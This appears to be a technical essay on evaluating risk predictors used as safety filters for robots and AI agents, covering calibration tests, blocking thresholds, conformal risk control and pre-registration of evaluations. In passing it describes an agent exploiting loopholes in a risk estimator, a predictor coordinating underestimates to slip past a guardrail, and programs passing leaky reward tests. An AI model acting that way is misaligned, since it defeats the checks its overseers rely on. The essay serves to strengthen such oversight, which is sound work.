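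The reported accuracies suggest a related mix-up. NEXUS can allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or ask for a revision. For the adopted thresholds, the paper gives the test-set accuracy of these choices as 0.641 in some places and 0.667 in others. No whole number of plans out of 128 gives 0.667, but 42 out of 63 does, so the higher figure probably comes from the threshold plans. The paper compares it with 0.651 for another pair of thresholds, which fits 41 out of 63. If both figures come from those 63 plans, the two settings differ by one correct choice. A log with one row per plan and a column for the split would show which plans each figure came from.

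The benchmark is also small and repetitive. Nine templates generated 420 of the plans, about 47 each, so a random division puts near-copies in every split. Holding out whole templates would be a fairer test. A separate stress test of 200 plans excluded any plan whose wording was too close to another's. NEXUS intervened on 16 of 35 safe plans in the stress test, compared with 1 of 25 in the main test. The stress test was harder by design, so near-copies explain at most part of that difference.

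Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 on the 128 test plans. The second figure is about what a perfectly calibrated predictor would score on a test this small. With the reported Brier score of 0.041, such a predictor would have an average ECE of roughly 0.8 · √(0.041/128), or 0.014, and more if its predictions were spread over several bins. The result is consistent with good calibration on plans from these templates, but it is little evidence of good calibration on plans that real agents write.

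### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose developers save 20 checkpoints whose true Brier scores are identical, measure each with a standard error of 0.004, and keep the one with the lowest measured score. Measurement error alone determines which checkpoint they keep. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true score, so the chosen checkpoint looks 1.87 × 0.004, or about 0.0075, better than it is.

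That is a large error for the running example, where perfect recalibration would improve the Brier score by only 0.0018. Reducing the standard error to 0.004 also requires about 1,900 pairs per checkpoint, since the example's 1,000 pairs give 0.0056. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.0047 for the best of five to 0.010 for the best of 100.

Testing every checkpoint on the same saved states reduces the bias, because a lucky set of states helps all of them. If the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.75 between checkpoints, the bias is half as large. The bias is also smaller when one checkpoint really is much better than the rest, since luck then has less influence on the choice.

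Developers can remove this bias by measuring the winner again on a test set that nobody has opened. Luck in the earlier test has no effect on new episodes, so the selection does not bias the new score. Each test set can be used this way only once. If developers dislike the result, change the predictor and test on the same set again, they are selecting by its results and the bias returns. In a simulator, they can generate a new test set from fresh seeds and layouts. With human-labeled conversations or a physical robot, a new test set may take weeks to produce, so it makes sense to save it for a checkpoint that developers intend to use.

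### How often to log

Frequent checkpoints catch brief problems, but every one needs its own episodes. With a budget of 100,000 test episodes and one pair from each, developers could test 100 checkpoints with 1,000 episodes or 20 checkpoints with 5,000:

| | 100 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a 6.6% violation rate | 0.8 points | 0.35 points |
| Standard error of the Brier score | 0.0056 | 0.0025 |
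| Bias from choosing the best of equals | 0.014 | 0.005 |

More frequent testing on the same budget therefore makes each result noisier and almost triples the selection bias. But if checkpoints are 50,000 training steps apart, the tests will miss a 5,000-step burst of violations nine times out of ten.

One compromise is to run 200 episodes at most checkpoints and 5,000 at every tenth. For 100 checkpoints, that takes 68,000 episodes, compared with 500,000 for running 5,000 at every checkpoint. With 200 episodes, a measured violation rate of 6.6% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. That is enough data to notice a jump to 15%, but not to check calibration at several levels of risk.

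Developers can also count violations continuously during training, without running extra episodes. These counts are a poor substitute for a test, because the policy keeps changing and often tries random actions to learn, but they can reveal a burst of violations between two checkpoints. Developers should therefore save copies of the policy and predictor more often than they test them. A saved copy takes up only disk space, and if the training record shows something odd, they can go back and run test episodes on the copies from that period.

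## How are the thresholds for blocking an action and for passing an evaluation chosen?

Developers have to choose two thresholds. The filter blocks any action whose predicted risk is at or above the blocking threshold, which should depend on how much harm violations and needless stops cause. A checkpoint passes the evaluation if a metric meets the acceptance threshold, which should depend on how much miscalibration developers can tolerate and how much evidence they want.

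### Blocking by expected cost

Suppose that stopping the warehouse robot costs one minute of work and a collision costs an hour. If an action has risk p, allowing it costs 60p minutes on average, while blocking it always costs one minute. Blocking is cheaper when 60p is more than 1. In general, the filter should block an action when:

p > cost of blocking / cost of a violation

Here the threshold is 1/60, or 1.7%. The table applies it to the running example, treating the observed frequencies as the real risks:

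| Predicted risk | Real risk | Pairs | Cost if allowed | Cost if blocked | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 800 | 960 | 800 | Allow |
| 0.10 | 10% | 120 | 720 | 120 | Block |
| 0.30 | 40% | 50 | 1,200 | 50 | Block |
| 0.80 | 60% | 30 | 1,080 | 30 | Block |

The filter reduces the total time lost from 3,960 minutes to 1,160. Its only mistake is to allow the 800 pairs in the first row, which loses 960 minutes, whereas blocking them would lose 800. The predicted risk for those pairs is off by just one percentage point, but the threshold lies between the predicted and the real risk. The 20-point error in the last row has no effect on the total because the filter would block those actions either way.

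With the correct risks, the filter would block all 1,000 actions, losing 1,000 minutes, and the robot would never move. The risk predictions would need better resolution, not just better calibration, to avoid this.

Rough estimates of the time lost are often enough. If a collision loses anywhere between 10 and 50 minutes, allowing the first group and blocking the rest loses the least time. The exact figure matters only near those limits.

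The rule assumes that blocking removes all risk. If the robot's fallback, such as braking hard, has its own risk r, the filter should compare p − r with the threshold. The rule also treats each decision as the last chance to prevent the violation. If developers labeled the pairs with the filter off, 60p overstates the expected harm from allowing an action, because the filter might still stop the robot later. The rule also requires p to be a real probability, so it doesn't work directly with a discounted or deliberately conservative critic.

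### Planning for the worst plausible theory

A predicted risk of 5% might mean that every plausible theory of the situation gives a risk of 5%, or that one theory in twenty predicts certain disaster and the others predict no danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies filters that rely on the more pessimistic of the plausible theories instead of the average.

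The researchers tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known set of features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent updates the theories' probabilities after every reward. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit near the average reward of a typical best arm, so the agent faces more danger as it finds better arms. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the filter rejects every arm.

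The researchers compared four filters, which they call guardrails:

| Guardrail | Risk that it compares with the blocking threshold |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The risk under the true theory, which a real filter couldn't know |
| Average | The average risk over all theories, weighted by their probabilities |
| Single cautious theory | The risk under the theory with the highest product of probability and risk |
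| Cautious set | The highest risk under any theory in a set of plausible ones |

A setting α between 0 and 1 determines which theories are plausible enough to include in the cautious set. A theory is included if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail prevented nearly all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at a threshold of 10%. Small risks add up over an episode, so 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Keeping the risk of a whole episode below 1% would require each of 25 equally risky actions to have a risk below 0.04%.

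The average guardrail also prevented explosions at low thresholds, though it generally earned less reward than the cheating one. With α near 0, the cautious set rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious set performed much like the average guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The single cautious theory was about as restrictive as the cautious set with a low α. The cautious guardrails therefore had no clear advantage over the average one in this experiment.

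The cautious set is guaranteed not to underestimate the risk in at least a share 1 − α/P of cases, where P is the true theory's initial probability. Here P is 1/1,024, so an α of 0.0001 guarantees about 90%, and any α above 0.001 guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the measured share was much higher than guaranteed, but most of the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to underestimates.

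Bengio and colleagues could calculate the probabilities of all 1,024 theories exactly, which nobody could do for a robot in a real warehouse. They list approximation errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

### Comparing an action with abstaining

In their 2026 proposal for a disinterested AI predictor, Bengio and colleagues measure risk relative to doing nothing. The predictor estimates two probabilities of harm, one if the system gives an answer and one if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm from answering exceed the log-odds of harm from abstaining by more than a threshold.

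This resembles the p − r version of the cost rule, but log-odds treat small risks very differently. If answering raises the risk of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. They rise by about the same amount if the risk goes from 0.01% to 0.03%, so a log-odds threshold would treat the two cases almost identically. With the costs above, the cost rule would block the first answer, which adds two percentage points of risk, and allow the second, which adds 0.02 points. A log-odds threshold is therefore hard to justify by cost alone, unless developers adjust it to the risk of abstaining.

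The paper also proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. To get past the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem assumes that these predictors are rare before training and that training doesn't make them much more common among predictors with similar errors. To support this assumption, the paper requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

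The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also defines safety relative to the best prediction from the available data, which may differ from the real risk. Even if its assumptions hold, developers would still need to compare the guardrail's probabilities with outcomes.

### Conformal risk control

Developers can also start from a budget, such as "at most 5% of proposed actions may be executed and cause a violation". Conformal risk control finds a threshold that meets this budget, even if the scores are badly calibrated. It requires n calibration examples with known outcomes, none of which developers used to train the predictor. For a budget b, the method chooses the highest threshold for which:

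(violations among the allowed calibration actions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is a violation. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof in two steps. First, if the threshold were chosen with the next action's outcome already known, the choice would treat all n + 1 actions alike, so the chance that the next one is an executed violation would be at most b. Second, the real threshold is calculated as if the next action were a violation, so it is never higher than the threshold in the first step. Lowering the threshold can never allow more violations, so the chance is still at most b.

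With a 5% budget, the running example can include at most 49 executed violations. Allowing everything up to a predicted risk of 0.30 gives 48 violations, so the filter would block only the 30 pairs at 0.80. It would allow 50 actions that led to violations 40% of the time. Using the costs above, the total loss would be 2,910 minutes, compared with 1,160 for the cost rule. The budget limits the average over all actions, so the filter can allow a few very dangerous actions if there are many safe ones. With a 2% budget, it would allow only the first group, as the cost rule does, and with a 1% budget it would block everything.

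Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use this method for agents that operate phone apps. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or typed text. If the score is above the threshold, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. In a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% budget, the method set the threshold at 0.952. The scores probably overstate the risk, because the researchers trained the scoring model on roughly equal numbers of harmful and safe actions and gave the harmful ones extra weight. A threshold of 0.952 would be far too high if the scores were calibrated probabilities, but the conformal method uses only their order.

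The filter executed 967 of the actions, and 26 of those were harmful. That is 2.4% of all proposed actions and 2.7% of executed ones. The guarantee covers only the first percentage, although Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The two rates can differ widely. A filter that executes only ten of every 100 proposed actions, five of them harmful, meets a 5% budget even though half of the actions it executes are harmful.

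In a separate experiment on the second model, the same threshold led to 5.67% executed harm, which is over the budget. If both experiments used the same 1,075 actions, the filter executed 36 more actions in this one, 35 of them harmful. This may be because the second model released actions that the threshold had stopped, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

On 150 tasks written to provoke harm, 4.4% of CORA's steps were harmful and executed, compared with 3.6% for the phone agent AutoGLM without the filter. CORA was much better at choosing the right response to a harmful action. On the MobileRisk benchmark, it flagged 76% of unsafe cases but also 54% of safe ones.

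The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information and the next action could equally well have been any of the calibration actions. CORA's 150 harmful tasks don't meet this condition, because the researchers deliberately wrote them independently of the calibration data. Steps within an episode share a situation, so they aren't exchangeable with steps from other episodes either. The researchers keep each episode in a single split, which prevents leaks between splits but doesn't make the steps independent. The running example avoids this dependence by taking one pair from each episode.

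Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets. In the running example, 48 executed violations in 1,000 pairs give a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.3%, so the real rate at the chosen threshold could easily be above 5%.

### When the policy keeps changing

Training breaks exchangeability, because each new checkpoint proposes different actions. Prinster and colleagues therefore use data from an old, safe policy to limit how far a new policy may depart from the old one. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at a multiple of the old policy's probability, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the old policy takes a shortcut 1% of the time and the new one would take it 40% of the time. A multiple of 5 caps the shortcut's probability at 5%, and rescaling raises it to about 8%.

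To choose the multiple, the method estimates the risk from old examples, giving more weight to those the new policy would produce more often. It starts with a small multiple and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the budget. In a test on designing artificial sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became invalid, while the method kept the invalid share near the chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change and that developers can calculate each policy's probabilities. It also holds only on average, with a small allowance that depends on how much one example can change the chosen multiple.

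Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, update the blocking threshold while a language model continues to learn. An automatic checker marks each answer as correct or wrong, and the system keeps an evidence score for every candidate threshold. With a 5% error limit, for example, the score might rise by 2.5% after each correct answer below the threshold and fall by 47.5% after each wrong one. If the real error rate were 5% or more, the score wouldn't grow on average, and the chance that it would ever reach 20 would be at most 5%. A score of 20, which takes 122 correct answers in a row to reach, is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe. With several candidate thresholds, the required score is higher. The system uses the highest threshold that has enough evidence.

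This approach has two advantages over the method in CORA. It limits the error rate among released answers, and the limit applies at all times, with a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. In 480 simulated streams of questions, the error rate never exceeded the budget. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within the budget, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 settings. The new method also stayed within the budget in tests with five real models that were learning between rounds, and it released at least half of their answers. However, the error budgets in those five tests were between 15% and 40%, far above what most safety rules would permit.

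Khosravi and Huo assume that the checker is reliable and that the range of safe thresholds drifts only to a limited extent. The checker also has to grade answers that the system withholds, or there would be no evidence for raising the threshold. Withheld text is easy to grade, but it is impossible to grade movements that a real robot was blocked from making.

### Turning a score into a pass or a fail

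A good predictor can get a bad calibration score by chance, so in 2026 Valentin proposed statistical tests with a known probability of failing a good predictor. The tests are for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperature or a robot's position, where overconfidence means the stated intervals are too narrow. In one example, a two-sided test rejected a year of daily temperature forecasts because they were slightly biased, but a one-sided test passed them because their intervals were wide enough.

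A prediction about a violation has no interval, so the one-sided test looks for too many violations instead. For a group of n pairs with predicted risk q and k violations, developers calculate the chance of at least k violations if the true risk were q:

| Predicted risk | Expected violations | Actual violations | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 16 | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 54% |
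| 0.30 | 15 | 20 | 8.5% |
| 0.80 | 24 | 18 | 99.7% |

Four tests at the 5% level would give a good predictor four chances to fail. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a group fails only if its p-value is below 1.25%. The first group fails, so the predictor fails. The last group passes because overestimates don't count as failures.

A two-sided test would have to split the 1.25% between the two directions. No group has a chance below 0.625% in either direction, so the predictor would pass. The one-sided test is better at detecting underestimates because it doesn't test for overestimates.

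Valentin notes that Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for tests that share most of their data, such as tests of the 90% and 95% intervals of the same forecasts. Groups with different predicted risks share no pairs, so the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary here. But developers have to count every test. If any of 20 checkpoints could fail on any of four groups, there are 80 tests, so the limit for each is 0.06% and the first group would pass.

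If a predictor of continuous values fails, Valentin's remedy is to widen all its intervals. The equivalent for a risk predictor is to raise every estimate. Doubling the odds would change the four outputs to 2%, 18%, 46% and 89%. The predictor would then pass, but the filter would block more actions.

### Tolerance and the burden of proof

With enough data, every imperfect predictor fails a test for exact calibration. If the real risk is 10.5% when the predictor outputs 10%, a test with 1,000 pairs of predictions and outcomes will usually miss the difference, while a test with 100,000 will almost certainly detect it. Valentin therefore adds a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, and fails a predictor only if the data show an error larger than that.

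Those values are too loose for rare violations. With a tolerance of 0.05, an action with a predicted risk of 0.1% could have a real risk of 5.1%. Even a tolerance of 0.01 lets the running example pass, although violations in its largest group were twice as common as predicted. A relative tolerance, such as 1.5 times the predicted risk, works better when the blocking threshold is low.

This kind of test also presumes that the predictor is acceptable until there is evidence against it, so a test with only ten pairs would pass almost any predictor. For a safety claim, it is better to require evidence that the real risk is below the limit. In the first group, 16 violations in 800 pairs give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3.0%, which is above the limit of 2% (the predicted 1% plus a tolerance of 0.01). The group therefore fails if the developers must prove that the risk is low enough, even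 though it passes if the evaluators must prove that the risk is too high.

Changing the burden of proof also means developers don't need the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, as long as they must show that the risk in every group is below that group's limit. Adding groups then makes it harder for a bad predictor to pass.

### Testing while the data arrive

An ordinary test is valid only if developers decide when to stop before looking at the results. Someone who checks after every episode will eventually see a bad result by chance. Valentin avoids this with a running evidence score called an e-value, which works like Khosravi and Huo's but measures evidence against the predictor.

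Suppose the predictor outputs 1% and developers want to detect a real risk of 2%. They start a score at 1, double it after each violation, and multiply it by 0.98/0.99 after each pair without one. If the predictions are right, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so developers can use 20 as the alarm threshold. In the running example, the 800 pairs and 16 violations give a final score of about 23, which would trigger the alarm. Developers need to know each outcome before adding the next pair, which is another reason to take one pair per episode. To judge each checkpoint separately, they should also restart the score at each one.

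In Valentin's test, a simulated robot tracked its position without accounting for a steady drift. When the drift was twice the normal amount, the alarm sounded within 500 steps in nine of 20 runs, typically after about 143 steps. With half the normal drift, it never sounded. The monitor therefore gave few false alarms but missed more than half of the badly miscalibrated runs.

### Conventional limits

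Researchers often use a round number as an acceptance threshold. For example, in *Causal-Audit*, Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026) include an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05 among their evidence of good calibration. Their tool estimates whether a method for finding causes in time-series data will fail on a given data set. They derive the tool's rule for withholding a recommendation from how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so the rule, unlike a fixed ECE limit, changes when those harms change.

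An ECE of 0.05 has little justification as the passing limit for a safety filter. The running example's predictor passes with an ECE of 0.019, but it wrongly allows 800 actions at a blocking threshold of 1.7%. A predictor that outputs 50% for actions with a real risk of 10% would fail badly, even though the filter would correctly block all of them.

Developers can instead require evidence that the actions the filter allows have a real risk below the blocking threshold. In the running example, these are the 800 pairs with a predicted risk of 1%. The upper bound on their real risk is 3.0%, which is above the blocking threshold of 1.7%, so the checkpoint would fail. If their real risk were 1%, developers would need about 2,000 such pairs to give the checkpoint an 80% chance of passing.

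## What does fixing thresholds and splits in advance prevent?

The running example failed the previous section's one-sided test because 16 of the 800 pairs with a predicted risk of 1% led to violations. But the developers could now analyse the same data differently:

| Change after seeing the result | Chance of at least this many violations | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.25% | Fail |
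| Drop one episode with a violation because the contact sensor lagged | 1.7% | 1.25% | Pass |
| Count violations within 45 steps instead of 50, when one came at step 48 | 1.7% | 1.25% | Pass |
| Merge the two lowest groups | about 5% | 1.67% | Pass |
| Test for errors in both directions | 0.8% | 0.625% | Pass |

Every number in the table is correct, and each change can be justified. Lagging sensors can give false readings, larger groups are less noisy, and many statisticians prefer two-sided tests. But a reader who saw only one of the last four rows would not learn about the failure.

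Other choices have the same effect. Earlier, merging the top two bins halved the ECE, and a predictor that output exact zeros scored better than the base rate with one clipping limit and worse with another. Developers can also raise the acceptance limit or run the same analysis on another checkpoint. If the real risk in the lowest group is 2%, a test of 800 pairs passes that group about 47% of the time. If five checkpoints all have this flaw and each gets its own test episodes, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes on that group.

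Developers can skew results without meaning to. They usually look harder for bugs after a failure than after a pass, so they tend to fix only the mistakes that hurt the result. Trying analyses until one gives the desired result is known as "p-hacking". *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adds that commercial developers have a strong incentive to choose benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that make their systems look good.

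Medicine and psychology have had the same problem, and their main remedy is pre-registration. Researchers write down their analysis plan before they see any results and deposit it where they can't alter it. Most countries require this for clinical trials.

### What the plan has to fix

A plan prevents these changes only if it leaves little to interpret. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a useful standard for one part of it: an outsider who reads the plan should be able to tell which models qualify for the test. The same standard suits every other choice. For the warehouse robot, a plan might include:

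| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Any collision within 50 steps, with the filter off |
| Checkpoint | The first one saved after 2 million training steps |
| Test data | 3,000 new episodes from listed seeds and layouts, with one random pair from each |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 3,000 episodes, whatever the results so far |
| Exclusions | None; if the simulator crashes, count a violation |
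| Scoring | Bin edges, clipping limit, groups and the exact version of the code |
| Blocking threshold | 1.7%, with the cost estimates behind it |
| Acceptance threshold | 95% upper bound on the real risk of allowed actions below 1.7% |
| Action on failure | Stop training, publish the result, and use new episodes for any retest |

If the developers also plan to test the robot in unusual conditions, they should list those too.

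The plan should list the test layouts by name, because a split is as easy to change as a threshold. Suppose the robot does badly in three of the test layouts. If the developers draw a new random split with 15% of layouts for testing, there is a 61% chance (0.85³) that all three fall outside the test set. The developers can then retrain the robot and report a correctly measured score on easier layouts.

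Without the last row of the table, developers under pressure might call a failed test "informative" and carry on training. It is easier for them to agree to stop before they know whether they will have to.

### A training run that failed its registered test

*ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) builds this rule into software for training drones. Before training starts, the software writes the plan to a file. A monitor reads its limits from that file, so nobody has to retype them, and halts the run if the policy fails a test.

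The researchers trained a policy to imitate a scripted controller, using 31,415 episodes recorded in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The training loss, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the controller's, fell from 0.368 to 0.0595. The registered plan then required the policy to succeed in at least 85% of 200 test episodes. It didn't, and the monitor halted the run before the next training stages.

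Ma and colleagues concluded from the loss curve that the network was too small. They replaced it with one about 50 times larger, and the validation loss fell to 0.006. But the new policy failed in all 200 episodes because the drone flew out of the arena every time. The low loss showed only that the policy could copy the controller in situations the controller had visited, and small errors soon took the drone outside them. Without a criterion fixed in advance, it would have been tempting to continue because the loss had improved tenfold.

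The drone didn't hit any obstacles in those 200 episodes, which Ma and colleagues present as strong evidence for their collision filter. This was not the registered criterion, and the evidence is weaker than they suggest because half of the episodes took place in open space. Zero collisions in the other 100 is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 3%. A drone that leaves the arena may also spend little time near obstacles. In one episode the researchers examined, the drone ended about 141 metres from the nearest obstacle. A registered test of the filter could have required a minimum number of close approaches.

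Automatic enforcement can also fail. The monitor also had an alarm for overfitting, which is when a policy does much better on its training data than on new data. In the second run, the validation loss ended four times as high as the training loss, but a bug in the code that loaded the plan kept the alarm from going off. Developers can check for this by feeding the monitor, for each alarm, a made-up result that should trigger it.

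### What a hash proves

The drone software also computes a cryptographic hash of the plan using SHA-256. The hash is a code that is always 64 characters long and depends on every character in the file. Changing "85%" to "75%" would give a completely different code, and there is no publicly known way to make a second file with the same code. A plan that matches its hash is therefore the same file that someone hashed.

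A hash of the plan doesn't show when the plan was written. A developer could write a plan after seeing the results, hash it and claim that it is a month old. Ma and colleagues describe recording the hash in the run's own files, which gives an outsider no independent evidence of the plan's date.

Someone other than the developers has to record the plan's date. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted store each plan with its upload time. If the plan contains secret test prompts, developers can deposit only a hash of the plan and reveal the plan itself after the evaluation. They should add random characters to a short plan before hashing it, or outsiders could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash.

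Even a dated hash of a plan doesn't prove that the developer had no other plans. Suppose a developer privately registers 20 plans, each of which gives a bad predictor an independent 5% chance of passing. The predictor has a 64% chance of passing at least one, and the developer can then publish that plan and hide the others. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects pre-registration in every field and that registries already limit it. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a delay. Neither measure would catch someone who used several registries. The safeguard for safety evaluations would be stronger if one auditor received all of a developer's plans and published how many there were.

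### When scoring creates the finding

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the best example of how much these choices matter in AI safety. The study used four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers to test whether six language models remain as safe when they work inside a scaffold, a program that splits up, repeats or reviews their work. Its plan, registered with the Open Science Framework, fixed the hypotheses, the scoring and a margin of two percentage points within which a difference would count as negligible. The plan also listed 29 analysis choices that could affect the results.

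One of these choices was how to recognize a refusal. The plan specified a language model as judge, but an earlier version of the paper searched for keywords. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings and concluded that keyword searches would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. When the judge scored the same answers, a 28.6-point drop in agreement disappeared, a 14.2-point fall for the model DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and the measured rate of information leaks fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

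The registration didn't prevent this departure from the plan, but it let readers compare the paper with the plan, and Gringras went back to the registered judge. Registering a scoring method doesn't make it accurate, however. When GPT-5.2 rescored 50 answers from the benchmark on refusals, its agreement with the official labels was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49.

Exclusion rules also affected the results. A scaffold called ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers to multiple-choice questions as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he excluded them. Either rule is defensible, so the choice between them alone determined whether the scaffold appeared to help or harm.

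The study's main finding held under such changes. A scaffold called map-reduce, which breaks a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The effect was statistically significant in all 18 combinations of three analytic choices, and in 233 of a broader set of 256 combinations. But these combinations cover only some of the 29 listed choices, and the plan was to test 1,000 to 2,000.

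Gringras also registered a follow-up experiment on new questions, but all 600 questions came from the main data set. He didn't run the registered statistical tests either, and presents the results as descriptive. Readers can see that he breached the registered split because the plan specified new data.

### Badly chosen thresholds

Fixing a threshold early doesn't make it a good one. Before collecting their 31,415 episodes, Ma and colleagues ran 1,000 trial episodes to predict how often the scripted controller would succeed:

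| Scene | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 100% | 99.7% |
| One fixed obstacle | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| Several obstacles | 40% | 44.6% |
| Moving obstacle | 31% | 34.1% |

They report that the last two predictions were off by 10.6 and 6.7 standard deviations, and warn that trial runs can systematically underestimate success in harder scenes. But this calculation treats the predictions as exact. If the trial had the same mix of scenes as the full run, the 40% prediction came from about 260 episodes and had a standard error of 3.0 points. The gap of 4.6 points is then about 1.5 standard errors, and the gap for moving obstacles is less than one, so chance could explain both. A team that had registered "within two points of the trial run" as its acceptance threshold would have failed for no good reason. A threshold based on a trial run should allow for the trial's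 uncertainty.

Zhang (2026) reports making a related mistake in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study is about training language models to program with RLVR, using a set of tests as the automatic check, and some of these tests also accept wrong programs. Before the main experiment could start, the method for labelling programs as genuinely wrong had to pass a registered check. It failed because eight of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. A replacement check also failed when evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts.

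Zhang calls the second failure a design error that was predictable from the plan's own numbers. The next version of the plan added a rule that nobody may adopt a check without first showing that a sound method would pass it at least 80% of the time. For example, if evidence would overturn 10% of a sound method's verdicts and the check allows at most one overturned verdict in 20, the method would pass only 39% of the time. Similarly, the robot with half the permitted violation rate had only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 clean episodes.

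The main experiment compared two ways of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 stricter ones. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Under the plan, the original tests would count as harmless if they lowered performance on new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Six ways of calculating the bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07, so the original tests counted as harmless under all of them.

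The 1.5-point margin is harder to defend. Training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the new tasks, so a loss just inside the margin could have cancelled at least half the benefit. The registration shows that Zhang didn't adjust the margin to fit the result, but readers still have to decide whether it was strict enough.

### Unplanned findings

Pre-registration leaves room for unexpected results, which may be the most important ones, because developers can still explore their data as long as they label what they find. Zhang marks every claim as confirmatory, exploratory or a check of the instruments. For example, Zhang ran an unplanned analysis on 47 new tasks whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs. Models trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse on these tasks than the others, and the difference had the same sign for all five seeds.

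Zhang also tried 106 valid ways of choosing the tasks, and the original choice ranked 43rd by statistical strength. After a correction for the freedom to choose tasks, the p-value was between 0.09 and 0.39, depending on the method, so the effect could well be chance. Zhang adds that even this correction covers only one of the choices in the analysis.

In a safety evaluation, labelling an analysis as unplanned should limit what developers claim from it without preventing them from acting on it. If an unplanned analysis suggests that a robot hits people at dusk, the developers should stop using the robot at dusk immediately and confirm the finding later. If an unplanned analysis suggests that the robot is safe, they need new data before anyone relies on that finding.

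### Testing a model that does not exist yet

Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet, but anyone can query a released language model thousands of times before registering a plan. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompts to that model in advance.

They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the true figure is presumably zero. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. They put both questions to 20 models, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. A combination counted as a "hack" of a model if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. On the next model released, 17 of 23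 hacks failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first suitable model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 49% to 97%.

Many of the diet hacks may have been luck. Each combination used only 100 pairs of days, so a model that guessed would have reached the 53% threshold 31% of the time. About 69% of these lucky results would then have failed on the next model, close to the 73% of hacks that did. This doesn't weaken the case for the method, because researchers who try many settings find lucky results like these, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether a deliberately misleading prompt would carry over to the next model.

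A researcher who waits for a newer model still needs a plan fixed in advance, because they could otherwise search for a setting that gives the desired result on that model. At least one of the 11 combinations still produced a false effect on four of the six models released after the registration.

The main drawback of fixing thresholds and splits in advance is having to wait for a new model to test. From August 2025 to May 2026, the median wait for the next suitable model was about ten days. Developers of a risk predictor would hardly wait at all, because training constantly produces new checkpoints. They can register the evaluation and apply it to the next checkpoint with unused seeds. They also need to write the evaluation code before the test instead of after it, but this adds little work overall.

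### Dated amendments

Developers should correct a plan that turns out to be mistaken. Whenever they change a plan, they should keep the original and add an amendment with the date, the reason and a list of the results that anyone had already seen. A version-control system such as Git can store these versions, but its dates come from the developer's own computer, so an outside service still has to record when each version arrived.

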